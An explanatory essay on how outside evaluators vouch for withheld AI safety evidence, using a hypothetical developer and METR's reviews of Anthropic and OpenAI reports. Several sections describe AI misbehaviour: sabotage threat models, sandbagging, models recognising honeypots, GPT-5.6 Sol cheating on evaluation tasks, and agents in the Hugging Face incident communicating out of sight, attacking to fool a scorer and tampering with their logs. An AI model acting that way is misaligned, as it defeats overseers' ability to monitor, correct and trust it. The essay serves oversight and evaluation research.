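# Third-party attestation in place of publishing withheld AI safety evidence

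## What does an attestation say in place of withheld evidence?

In third-party attestation, an outside body examines evidence that a company keeps private and then makes a public statement about it. Investors rely on this when they trust an auditor's opinion of a company's accounts without seeing the ledgers. Developers of the most capable AI systems have recently begun to use it for claims about safety. A developer may announce that criminals cannot get its chatbot to help them build a weapon, but withhold the test results because attackers could learn from them what to try. An evaluator, an auditor or a government institute (the attester) reads the results and makes a public statement about them. That statement is easy to misread, because an attester could make several quite different statements after reading the same results, and they can sound much alike.

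### Safety cases and what developers keep back

The withheld material usually belongs to a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The format comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the surge of interest in safety cases among AI researchers to 2024.

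*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a safety case for an imaginary developer. Its top claim is that the AI assistant, with its safeguards in place, does not pose risk above a set threshold. To support this claim, experts write a set of harmful requests, and a red team (people the developer pays to break its defences) tries to get the assistant to answer them. The developer plots how many requests each attacker gets answered against the hours spent, then combines those curves with an estimate of how much time a lone novice would be willing to spend. If the safeguards make a successful attempt take longer than most novices would be willing to spend, the estimated risk falls.

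The overall claim depends heavily on smaller ones: that the requests resemble what real attackers would ask, that the red team is more competent than the average novice, and that the assistant behaves in the test as it does in use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats some remaining doubt as normal even where most of the argument has strong support.

Much of this would be risky to publish. The requests form a list of dangerous questions, and the transcript of a successful attack is close to a set of instructions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers already withhold details of how they think someone might use AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that in biosecurity even the test questions and answer keys may be unsuitable to share widely. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI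 developers, similarly worries that descriptions of safeguards could help someone get around them.

Other redactions have more to do with competitors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists several in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had removed technical details of how it filters training data, how it trains its models, how its model generations differ, and where its internal research stood. It also withheld from the public an estimate of how much it had scaled up computing power for a newer model. It cited the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity. The company gave much the same reasons in October 2026, when it opened its offices to METR staff. It regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.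 NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that even those evaluators do not get customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a closed list of grounds for redaction, summarised in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). A developer could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Readers cannot check whether a developer has followed that last rule, because a redacted attack method looks the same as a redacted bad result. *Embedded Assessments* also lists reputational and legal exposure among the reasons developers are wary of close outside scrutiny.

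Showing the material to an outsider in private does not help the public much by itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's statement that it "may" give unredacted versions to vetted red teams or government agencies. The graders gave it 10 per cent on the use of external auditors, partly because they could not tell what the unredacted versions would contain. The quoted sentence also does not say that the recipient will report to anyone else, which an attestation requires.

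### The five parts of an attestation

A hypothetical company, Calder, sells an AI assistant and claims that its misuse safeguards withstand expert attackers. It bases this claim on a sixty-page red-team report. Calder hired twelve outside experts and gave each forty hours to get the assistant to answer fifty harmful requests about biological weapons. Eleven got nothing useful. The twelfth, in hour thirty-three, found a wording that drew partial answers to six requests. Calder fixed that vulnerability within a day but did not repeat the test with new attackers.

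Calder withholds the sixty-page report and publishes a two-paragraph summary instead. According to the summary, no expert found a general way to get past the safeguards. Alongside it, Calder publishes a one-page statement by Tarn, an independent evaluator that has read the full report.

The claim is Calder's sentence about expert attackers, the evidence is the red-team report, and the attester is Tarn. The reader is anyone outside Calder who has to decide whether to rely on the claim, such as a hospital buying the assistant or a legislator. Accountants have long insisted on keeping these roles separate. *The five elements*, a guide from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, names a practitioner who gives the conclusion, a responsible party who answers for the information, and intended users, at least one of whom must be someone other than the responsible party. Calder is the responsible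 party and remains so after Tarn has signed. CAMICO, an insurer of accountants, similarly says in its definition of an attestation engagement that the assertion under examination is the responsibility of another party.

The remaining element is the criteria, the standard against which Tarn judges the evidence, and this is where AI attestation is weakest. The red-team report is not enough to determine whether partial answers to six requests, after 480 hours of expert effort, count as withstanding attack. Someone must have decided beforehand what would count as failure. In describing the international assurance standard ISAE 3000, the accounting firm MHA lists completeness, reliability and neutrality among the qualities that suitable criteria need. Brundage and colleagues find no universally accepted criteria for frontier AI, and none with enough detail. Tarn will therefore probably fall back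 on its own judgement or on Calder's safety policy. In either case, it could usually publish the criteria without revealing much that would help an attacker, and readers need them even more when they cannot see the evidence.

### Five statements that sound alike

Tarn's page could carry any of the following sentences.

| Kind of statement | Tarn's wording | What Tarn judges |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | "Calder's misuse safeguards withstand expert attackers." | The claim against the world |
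| Support | "The red-team report supports Calder's claim that its safeguards withstand expert attackers." | The evidence against the claim |
| Fair summary | "Calder's published summary is a fair account of the red-team report." | The public text against the full text |
| Redaction | "Calder has good reason to withhold the report, and nothing in it would change a reasonable reader's conclusion." | The withheld text against Calder's reasons and against the public text |
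| Procedure | "Twelve outside experts attacked the safeguards for forty hours each, as Calder's protocol requires." | Calder's conduct against its protocol |

A hurried reader will probably take any of these statements for the truth statement, which is the one people want. It is also the hardest to sign honestly after only an afternoon with a document. Tarn would have to add what it knows from elsewhere about how such safeguards hold up. Evaluators sometimes do go that far. In 2025 METR agreed outright that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from two Claude models was low, drawing partly on its experience with earlier models. But a truth statement alone includes neither its grounds nor an expiry date. The missing date is a serious omission for safeguards in particular because, as Clymer and colleagues stress, their effectiveness can change after release as the pool of adversaries grows.

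In a support statement, Tarn takes Calder's report as genuine and complete and judges whether the conclusion follows. If Calder had tested thirty attackers and reported only the twelve with the most favorable results, Tarn could still sign in good faith, and the reader would not know about the omission. A conclusion can also be true but poorly supported, as when excellent safeguards have had only a weak test, or well supported but false, as when a decent test misses the one attack that works. In its 2025 review, METR judged support and truth separately. It agreed with Anthropic's main claim but identified at least one significant issue in the reasoning for it. A careful attester should hesitate to support Calder's conclusion. The evidence shows that eleven of twelve experts failed and that Calder patched the vulnerability the twelfth had found. Nobody then checked whether the patch worked,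 so "withstand" is slightly stronger than the evidence supports.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could publish a summary of an audit report with the auditor's attestation that the summary is fair, while the board, relevant executives and in some cases regulators receive the full text. In their version, the auditor wrote the report, so it is vouching for the company's summary of the auditor's own findings. Tarn would be vouching for Calder's summary of Calder's findings, which is a weaker assurance because a summary can be fair even if the test was poor. The fair-summary statement would still help prevent selective quotation. Calder's line about no "general method" is accurate but leaves out the six partial answers, and Tarn should refuse to sign until Calder adds them.

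The redaction statement contains two judgements, that the developer had a legitimate reason to withhold the text and that the text is not material, meaning that it would not change a reasonable reader's conclusion. Text can be legitimately withheld and still be material. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold its estimate of the growth in computing power, but also considered that estimate material to METR's own assessment, so the public knows that something important is missing and that it will not get it. Sometimes an attester addresses only one of the two judgements. In the one-sentence redaction note in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR states that, apart from what the report flags, no redacted information "was important to our conclusions". This addresses materiality but not whether withholding the information was justified. It also ties materiality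 to METR's conclusions, and a reader with a different question might have found the missing passages important. For example, an insurer looking at Calder might care less about whether the safeguards "withstand" attack than about how many hours the twelfth expert needed.

A reader learns the least about safety from the procedure statement, though its headcount and hours may make it look the most solid of the five. Tarn could sign the sentence in the table even if all twelve attackers had succeeded. The statement also doesn't show whether the protocol was any good, for instance whether forty hours is close to what a determined group would spend. An announcement that a review took place, with the dates and purpose but no findings, is even less informative. Charnock and colleagues warn that this could create a "false sense of security" if people take a developer's participation as a sign that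 its practices are adequate.

A single page can include several of these five statements, but none of them specifies how thoroughly the attester looked. Accountants express thoroughness as reasonable or limited assurance, and Brundage and colleagues have proposed four AI Assurance Levels for the same purpose.

### Reading a developer's evidence and running one's own tests

Tarn has only read what Calder produced, though it could also have hired its own attackers. Brundage and colleagues call it verification when an outsider confirms a specific claim, and evaluation when the outsider measures or analyses a system or a company's practices. Their term "audit" covers both. The Frontier Model Forum instead divides outside assessment by purpose, into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

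Most attestation is confirmation, in which the assessor works within the developer's own framework and checks whether the developer did the work properly and whether its conclusions follow. The Forum describes three ways to do this. In a holistic review, the assessor traces the argument from results to conclusion and looks for faults such as treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. In a methodology review, the assessor checks whether the tests measure what they are supposed to measure, such as whether Calder's fifty requests cover the hard steps in making a weapon or just textbook microbiology. The Forum concedes that both kinds of review can miss problems. Documents describe the intended design, which may differ from the system in operation, and a review of methods will not catch an error that appears only when someone runs the test. The third method, replication, catches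 some of those errors because the assessor re-runs the developer's tests. It is close to independent testing, but Tarn would still be using Calder's requests and scoring, so replication would not correct a badly chosen set of requests.

In robustness work, Tarn chooses its own attackers and requests instead of using the developer's methods, and tests whether the conclusion still holds. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute have done this kind of work on Anthropic's defences against misuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that they evaluated several iterations of the defences and that their findings helped the company strengthen its tools.

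Tests like these support a truth statement better than any amount of reading does, but the reader still has to trust others. Instead of relying on Calder for honest data and on Tarn for a competent reading of Calder's report, the reader now relies on Tarn for both, and Tarn will probably have to withhold its transcripts for the same reasons that Calder did. The Forum adds that the results of adversarial testing depend heavily on the testers' skill, and that the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after release.

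Supplementation means lending the developer expertise that it lacks. Tarn's biologists might help Calder write the fifty requests, which would very likely improve the test. But if Tarn later signed a support statement about the red-team report, it would be assessing some of its own work. A reader of the one-page statement could not know this unless Tarn had listed there everything it did for Calder.

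## What have AI evaluators vouched for so far?

METR has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic assesses the risks of its own models, and between them the reviews contain real examples of all five statements that Tarn might have signed. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded METR as a nonprofit in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its assessments back to March 2023 and records whether the developer took part in each. Some, such as those of two DeepSeek models, involved no company, so METR had only its own test results to report. Attestation becomes relevant when a developer shows METR something the public cannot see.

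### Four tests for a redaction

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a trial report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. It defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company examined nine ways this could happen, including a model poisoning its successors' training data and a model copying itself out of the company's control. It concluded that the risk was very low. Its main reasons were that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions.

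On August 20 a small team at METR received a draft in two versions, one complete and one with Anthropic's proposed cuts. Over the next ten weeks the team also read a draft review by Anthropic's internal stress-testing staff, samples of raw data from tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence behind the company's decision that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds for autonomy. The team asked Anthropic further questions in writing and on calls.

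Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions under four tests. METR describes how much the company removed and what kind of material it was (scope), and says whether it agrees with the company's public reasons (justification). It also weighs the company's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency (balance), and states whether any of the missing text bears on its own disagreements with the report (materiality).

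METR found the cuts relatively small and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurs, so readers can assume that nothing was cut from the unmarked passages. METR also accepted both of Anthropic's stated reasons for the cuts. Its impression was that disclosing each one would have benefited transparency or safety marginally or not at all. That last judgement is the most open to dispute, because a reader who values transparency more might weigh the same passage differently but cannot see it.

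METR judged that only two redactions were material, the estimate of computing power and the details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. The estimate was of "effective compute", the computing power a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with an unchanged set of algorithms, so it counts better algorithms as well as larger training runs. A large jump in effective compute from the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 would have made it riskier to assume that Opus 4 was still weak at complex tasks, and Anthropic could extend its main conclusion to Opus 4.1 only if the two models were much alike. METR asked Anthropic to summarise this information publicly, and the final report records that Anthropic shared it with METR.

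METR could not directly verify the compute estimate because it had no way to measure the compute itself. Anthropic first gave METR a little information about the method. Later it explained some of the intermediate figures and whether the model's final score on SWE-Bench, a programming test, matched what early training results had predicted. This let METR judge whether the estimate was plausible. For one of the two redactions that mattered most, the public therefore relies on a judgment that METR based on information from Anthropic.

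The rest of the review is a list of objections, most of which readers can follow and weigh without secret knowledge. For example, METR argued that a model's weakness to jailbreaks (prompts that get round its safeguards) is barely any evidence about whether it can handle complex tasks. It also argued that Opus 4 might conceal bad intentions "instinctively", without writing its reasoning down. METR graded each objection as minor, significant (it adds real uncertainty to a claim) or critical (it would probably overturn the report's conclusion), and found no critical ones.

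An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3. Anthropic revised the report in response to many of the points. But it settled some of the earlier issues by talking or writing to METR, which may have left readers of the public report no better informed, and some of the issues in the published review were new. The drop in the number of issues is therefore not a reliable measure of how much private review improved the report.

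### Questions that only the developer can answer

Even months of testing may not reveal whether a company trained a model to hide something. For such facts, METR uses an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that would undermine its work if they were false. The developer states whether it can confirm each assumption and briefly explains why. METR introduced the checklist in 2025 for its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 and gave Anthropic a similar one at the start of the sabotage review.

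Several items on the checklist concern the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. METR reads this text for signs that a model is cheating or sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. This is only useful if the text reflects what the model is actually doing, so the checklist covers whether the developer knows of any reason to think the text is misleading, and whether the developer penalised the model during training for writing about deception there. Such a penalty could teach the model to stop mentioning deception while continuing to deceive. Another item covers how much computation the model does between visible words, because a model that can work out a scheme during that computation need not write it down.

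The other items deal with capabilities and access. The developer confirms, if it can, that it did not train the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on dangerous abilities, that nobody saw the model sandbagging at any stage of training, and that monitoring that could have caught sandbagging was running. It also confirms that METR's access is good enough to get roughly the best performance the developer has seen internally, with no special tool or setting held back. The last kind of item covers anything else that researchers would consider essential.

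An answer to one of these questions is a developer representation, a claim that the attester accepts from the developer without independent proof. To make Anthropic's answers more reliable, METR asked the company to make them accessible to its employees, so that someone who knew an answer was false had a chance to notice. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, and Anthropic called for volunteers on its internal chat and let METR approach others privately. By the time of publication METR had interviewed one person, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is very thin evidence, but the idea is good and would be easy to expand. METR learned more from follow-up questions. When it pressed for details on an answer about training pressure on the chain of thought, Anthropic looked again and found that the answer may have been wrong.

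METR published the list of assumptions but not Anthropic's answers, or even which assumptions the company had confirmed. It stated publicly that Anthropic completed the checklist, a procedure statement that conveys very little. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) went further for GPT-5, stating that OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that the measured capabilities and the monitoring results were not misleading. Lucas Sato wrote for METR in an online discussion that the redactions from the GPT-5 report included details and specific language about the checklist and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

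The argument for keeping the answers private is that they describe how a company trains its models. METR (2026), in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, says it is valuable for developers to be able to share technical details with outsiders who will keep them confidential. This is a reasonable argument for withholding the explanations, but a weaker one for withholding the bare confirmations, at least on items such as whether METR could see the raw chain of thought, which would be of little use to a competitor. Publishing the confirmations would let readers see which assumptions the developer had declined to confirm.

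The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation of June 2026 also shows how much an evaluator can come to rely on information from the developer when its own test fails. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which it succeeds half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same setup, in one task by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, over 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) if the cheating runs were excluded. METR considered none of these figures robust.

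METR nevertheless concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had also supplied updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's Frontier Risk Report. The conclusion may well be right, but the independent measurement contributed much less to it than a reader would expect from an independent evaluation. METR warned the public not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked some of METR's conclusions.

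### "Issue resolved by private correspondence"

For the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR a draft sabotage report on February 11, 2026, answered more than two dozen questions about it, and sent a revised draft on March 3. METR reviewed both drafts and recommends that readers use its review of the first, which covers the report as first submitted. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* for the March draft lists every objection it dropped after the revisions: two significant issues, six minor ones, and one that private answers had already settled. This fixes the main weakness of the 2025 tally, because readers can see which objections METR dropped and look for the reason in the revised report. METR also moved from "Mostly agree" in its review of the February draft to "Agree" on one of Anthropic's four central claims, that Anthropic's current training practices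 are relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals.

METR applied the same four tests to five redactions, and this time it also questioned their labels. Anthropic had attributed four of them to "intellectual property protection". METR broadly accepted this but noted that one of the four passages contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had attributed the fifth to "public safety reasons", and METR would have added operational security. METR also thought that Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little downside. These corrections are small, but they are useful because only someone who has read the missing text can tell whether its label is accurate.

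METR judged that publishing the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, and that the redacted text had not greatly influenced METR's own conclusions. Anthropic also kept private some answers it gave METR in correspondence. METR did not review whether the report should have included them, so its favourable verdict on the redactions does not extend to those answers.

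Across the two reviews, some of the answers led METR to drop three objections, which it marked "Issue resolved by private correspondence", and to downgrade a fourth from significant to minor.

| METR's original doubt | Result | What the public learned of Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why does Opus 4.6 refuse AI safety research tasks less often than earlier models did? | Minor issue removed | That Anthropic gave some information about the cause |
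| Does the model reason openly about its decisions to cheat on impossible tasks? | Minor issue removed | That it generally does |
| How did it score on a test of rare, deliberate misbehaviour that Anthropic had set aside as unreliable? | Minor issue removed | That the score was low |
| Do the tasks used in training reward power-seeking? | Significant issue became minor | That Anthropic scanned the tasks, that the scan failed on 4 per cent of them, and that people then did a basic check of those |

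In the last three rows, METR relayed the substance of Anthropic's answer but not the data behind it. For the rare-misbehaviour test, Anthropic later added information to the report itself, and METR then dropped the matter. In the first row, readers learn only that METR had a doubt about the drop in refusals and that something Anthropic wrote resolved it. The drop could have come from a deliberate change in training or from a side effect that someone traced only later, and the public cannot tell which.

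In form, this is close to a pure case of attestation replacing evidence. With a redaction, readers can at least see where text is missing and why, but here they have only METR's word that it was satisfied. METR may not have seen evidence in any strong sense, either. It describes receiving information from Anthropic about Anthropic's own model, which may have been just another claim by the developer. The damage is limited because the doubt itself is public, so readers who think it important know what to ask, and because METR had rated it minor to begin with. METR could probably have reduced the gap further by naming the kind of cause involved without giving details.

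Private answers did not always reassure METR. Anthropic told METR about methodological problems in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and said that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. It published both reactions. Attestation is much less useful when the attester reports only the doubts that were resolved.

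### An "Uncertain" claim under a confident conclusion

METR marked one of the Opus 4.6 report's four central claims "Uncertain". The claim was that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment of its behaviour. That assessment relied heavily on artificial scenarios, including honeypots, which are designed to tempt a misbehaving model into revealing itself. METR expected that the model could recognise such scenarios as artificial, which would make good behaviour in them weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often the model recognised them or what difference this made.

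Misbehaviour had also turned up outside the assessment. METR counted 19 runs of its time-horizon tasks in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, but cautioned that it had not checked the two models in the same way. None of this came close to a model pursuing a coherent, dangerous plan, but METR thought it suggested that other misbehaviour, some of it possibly worse, might have gone unnoticed.

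Yet METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR explained that it would have been less confident had the model not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of capability. Part of its confidence therefore came from evidence that readers already had, and that an attester who has to sign before a model's release would lack. A few weeks without incident are some evidence that the model cannot easily do spectacular things, but the report also covers subtler dangers. A model that subtly weakened safety research inside Anthropic, or tampered with the training data of its successors, might leave no public trace in that time.

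### Agreeing with the claim but not with the evidence

In May 2026 METR distinguished more sharply than it had before between whether a claim was true and whether the evidence given for it was sufficient. Anthropic had argued, in one section of a broader risk report, that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agrees that the risk is very low but finds the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had been limited to that evidence.

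The main evidence was an internal survey of 16 employees. Its key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months. METR obtained the survey's wording privately and found that the most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45 per cent would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. Anthropic also introduced the survey as one of its main inputs on whether the model had reached a higher danger level, which METR thought might nudge employees towards answers that ruled this out.

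Five of the 16 participants had at first given less reassuring answers. Anthropic followed up with them, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned through correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, reasoning that this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR publicly called this a significant issue. It had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and found nothing in them to suggest that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

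No member of the public could have caught that error. METR's access let it do more than endorse or reject a conclusion. It also gave readers the flawed answer options and a correct count, neither of which they had before. METR then wrote a second version of the review on the assumption that Anthropic would correct its report. In it, METR makes a fair-summary statement that Anthropic's public summaries of the survey and of its monitoring for faster progress are generally consistent with the information METR received. METR still recommends the first version to readers.

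Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions in this section, although the argument relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring and the survey. A summary can withhold as much as a redaction without showing readers where material is missing. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

METR agreed with the conclusion largely because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any relevant science. It also left one step of the argument largely unexamined. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, presuming that a model unable to automate AI research would also be unable to automate dangerous work in fields such as biology. METR thought this was probably correct but lacked the expertise in weapons and cybersecurity to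 examine it deeply. Its agreement on that step therefore adds little to Anthropic's own judgement.

### Investigating the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a different kind of attestation, because METR had no developer report to check. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and produced their own account of what the agents had done.

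About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the exercise's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They based this conclusion on a copy of the agents' message board, about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents with their raw chains of thought, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. None of the full transcripts are public.

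METR did much more here to check whether it had the whole record. On its first visit it worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Seeing only the transcripts that a developer finds suspicious may give investigators a distorted picture, and METR noted the limits of its data in its draft reports. OpenAI invited the team back and gave it a second, overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR then drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. It estimated from the results that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing. This is much stronger evidence that nothing important was left out than a confirmed line on a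 checklist would be.

METR's attestation was not proof, because METR took OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, though it noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. The agents had also tampered with the record, disguising one command as another at some point in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the examples METR found were small and obvious tests of the technique, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

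The greater weakness is probably how METR read the material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far more than three people could read in six days, so METR delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, so anyone who relies on METR's report is also relying on a model that took part in the events. The analysis agents made errors that the team did not catch for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. METR saw no specific case of an analysis agent lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

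METR could publish even less. Its private report to OpenAI contained over 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed it to publish only thirty in the original wording. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. Each paraphrase is a small attestation, since the reader has to trust that it is faithful. At the top of the published report, METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

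That assurance covers only seven agreed questions about what the agents did and why. It does not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, how the behaviour arose in training or the company's plans for fixing it, and METR did not check the separate report that OpenAI published about the incident. The Decoder reported that METR wanted a wider investigation, in which independent researchers would establish whether such misbehaviour could be traced to particular training runs and whether the developer's countermeasures would address the causes. METR accepted that this might take weeks or months and that a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner. It did not vouch for anything about whether such an incident could happen again, which most buyers and legislators would still want to know.

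### Other evaluators, and a redaction that mattered

Other outside evaluators have played mostly supporting roles in these cases. Greenblatt, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation, came from a second organisation. During the 2025 sabotage review, Anthropic allowed METR to ask Apollo Research, another evaluator, what it had observed while testing an early version of Opus 4. Government institutes also test models before release, under different secrecy rules. The supply of reviewers is limited, and Barnes has complained that METR struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard. Not every risk report gets a review. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of the company's August 2026 report but had not done so.

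METR read the private version of that report while investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found. Anthropic had publicly claimed that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. The private text gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. Using figures from the private text, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two". This fair-summary judgement went against the developer. The public sentence reported the central estimate accurately but left most readers with the wrong impression of how close the company was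 to a doubling.

METR published the results of the eleven-week investigation on November 5, 2026. As The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported, METR estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. This may be the most consequential finding, because bottlenecks would keep AI progress from speeding itself up. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

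Here attestation replaced evidence on an important question, unlike the minor doubt about refusals. METR's note on redactions was also the opposite of the reassuring one it had attached to the Hugging Face report. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that some of the findings that "most informed our conclusions about risk were redacted". This tells readers that they are missing important reasons, and that METR does not always give the same reassurance about redactions.

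## How much should an attestation change a reader's mind?

A reader of one of METR's reviews has to decide how much weight to give its judgment, since METR has seen more of the evidence than they have. They can use probability theory to work this out from three numbers: how likely they thought the claim was before reading the review, how often METR would object to a false claim, and how often it would object to a true one.

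### Bayes' rule in terms of odds

Bayes' rule specifies how new evidence should change the probability of a claim. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose a hospital manager has read Calder's announcement and thinks there is a 0.70 chance that its safeguards withstand expert attackers. The manager's odds are 0.70 ÷ 0.30, or about 2.33. When Tarn's statement arrives, the manager should calculate:

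new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable Tarn's statement is if Calder's claim is true than if it is false. Let *d* be the chance that Tarn objects when the claim is false, and *f* the chance that it objects when the claim is true. If Tarn always publishes its verdict, a favourable statement has this likelihood ratio:

(1 − *f*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

Suppose Tarn wrongly objects to 5 per cent of true claims (*f* = 0.05) and catches 80 per cent of false ones (*d* = 0.8). The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75, so the manager's odds rise to about 11.1, a probability of about 0.92. If Tarn catches only 30 per cent of false claims, the ratio is about 1.36 and the manager's probability rises only to 0.76. Tarn's page could have the same wording in both cases.

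| Chance that Tarn objects to a false claim (*d*) | Likelihood ratio of a favourable statement | Belief after a favourable statement | Belief after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 1.36 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 4.75 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.98 | 0.11 |

In the top row, Tarn objects to false claims no more often than to true ones, so its verdict gives the reader no reason to change their mind. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom ranks news by the same ratios and calls a signal neutral if it is equally probable whatever the truth. A bare procedure statement is close to neutral, because Tarn could sign one whether the attackers had failed or succeeded.

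False alarms matter less to the value of a favourable statement. If *f* rose from 0.05 to 0.20, the ratio would fall only from 4.75 to 4. The same change would weaken Tarn's objections much more, since readers learn little from the objections of an attester that objects to almost everything. Belief after an objection would be 0.37 instead of 0.13.

The figures are invented, and a reader will seldom have a good estimate of *d*. It is also easy to overestimate, because *d* is the chance that Tarn objects when the safeguards are weak, not when the report is weak. If the red-team report contains no sign of trouble in a fifth of the cases where the safeguards would fail, Tarn cannot catch more than 80 per cent of false claims by reading alone, however carefully it reads. If the test is mediocre, a support statement may therefore justify a ratio not much above 1, even when the reader is excellent.

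The probability a reader should end up with depends on their starting probability as well as the ratio. The statement that took the hospital manager to 0.92 would take a legislator who began at 0.30 only to 0.67, so the two could still disagree about Calder even if they agreed entirely about Tarn.

### One favourable result out of three

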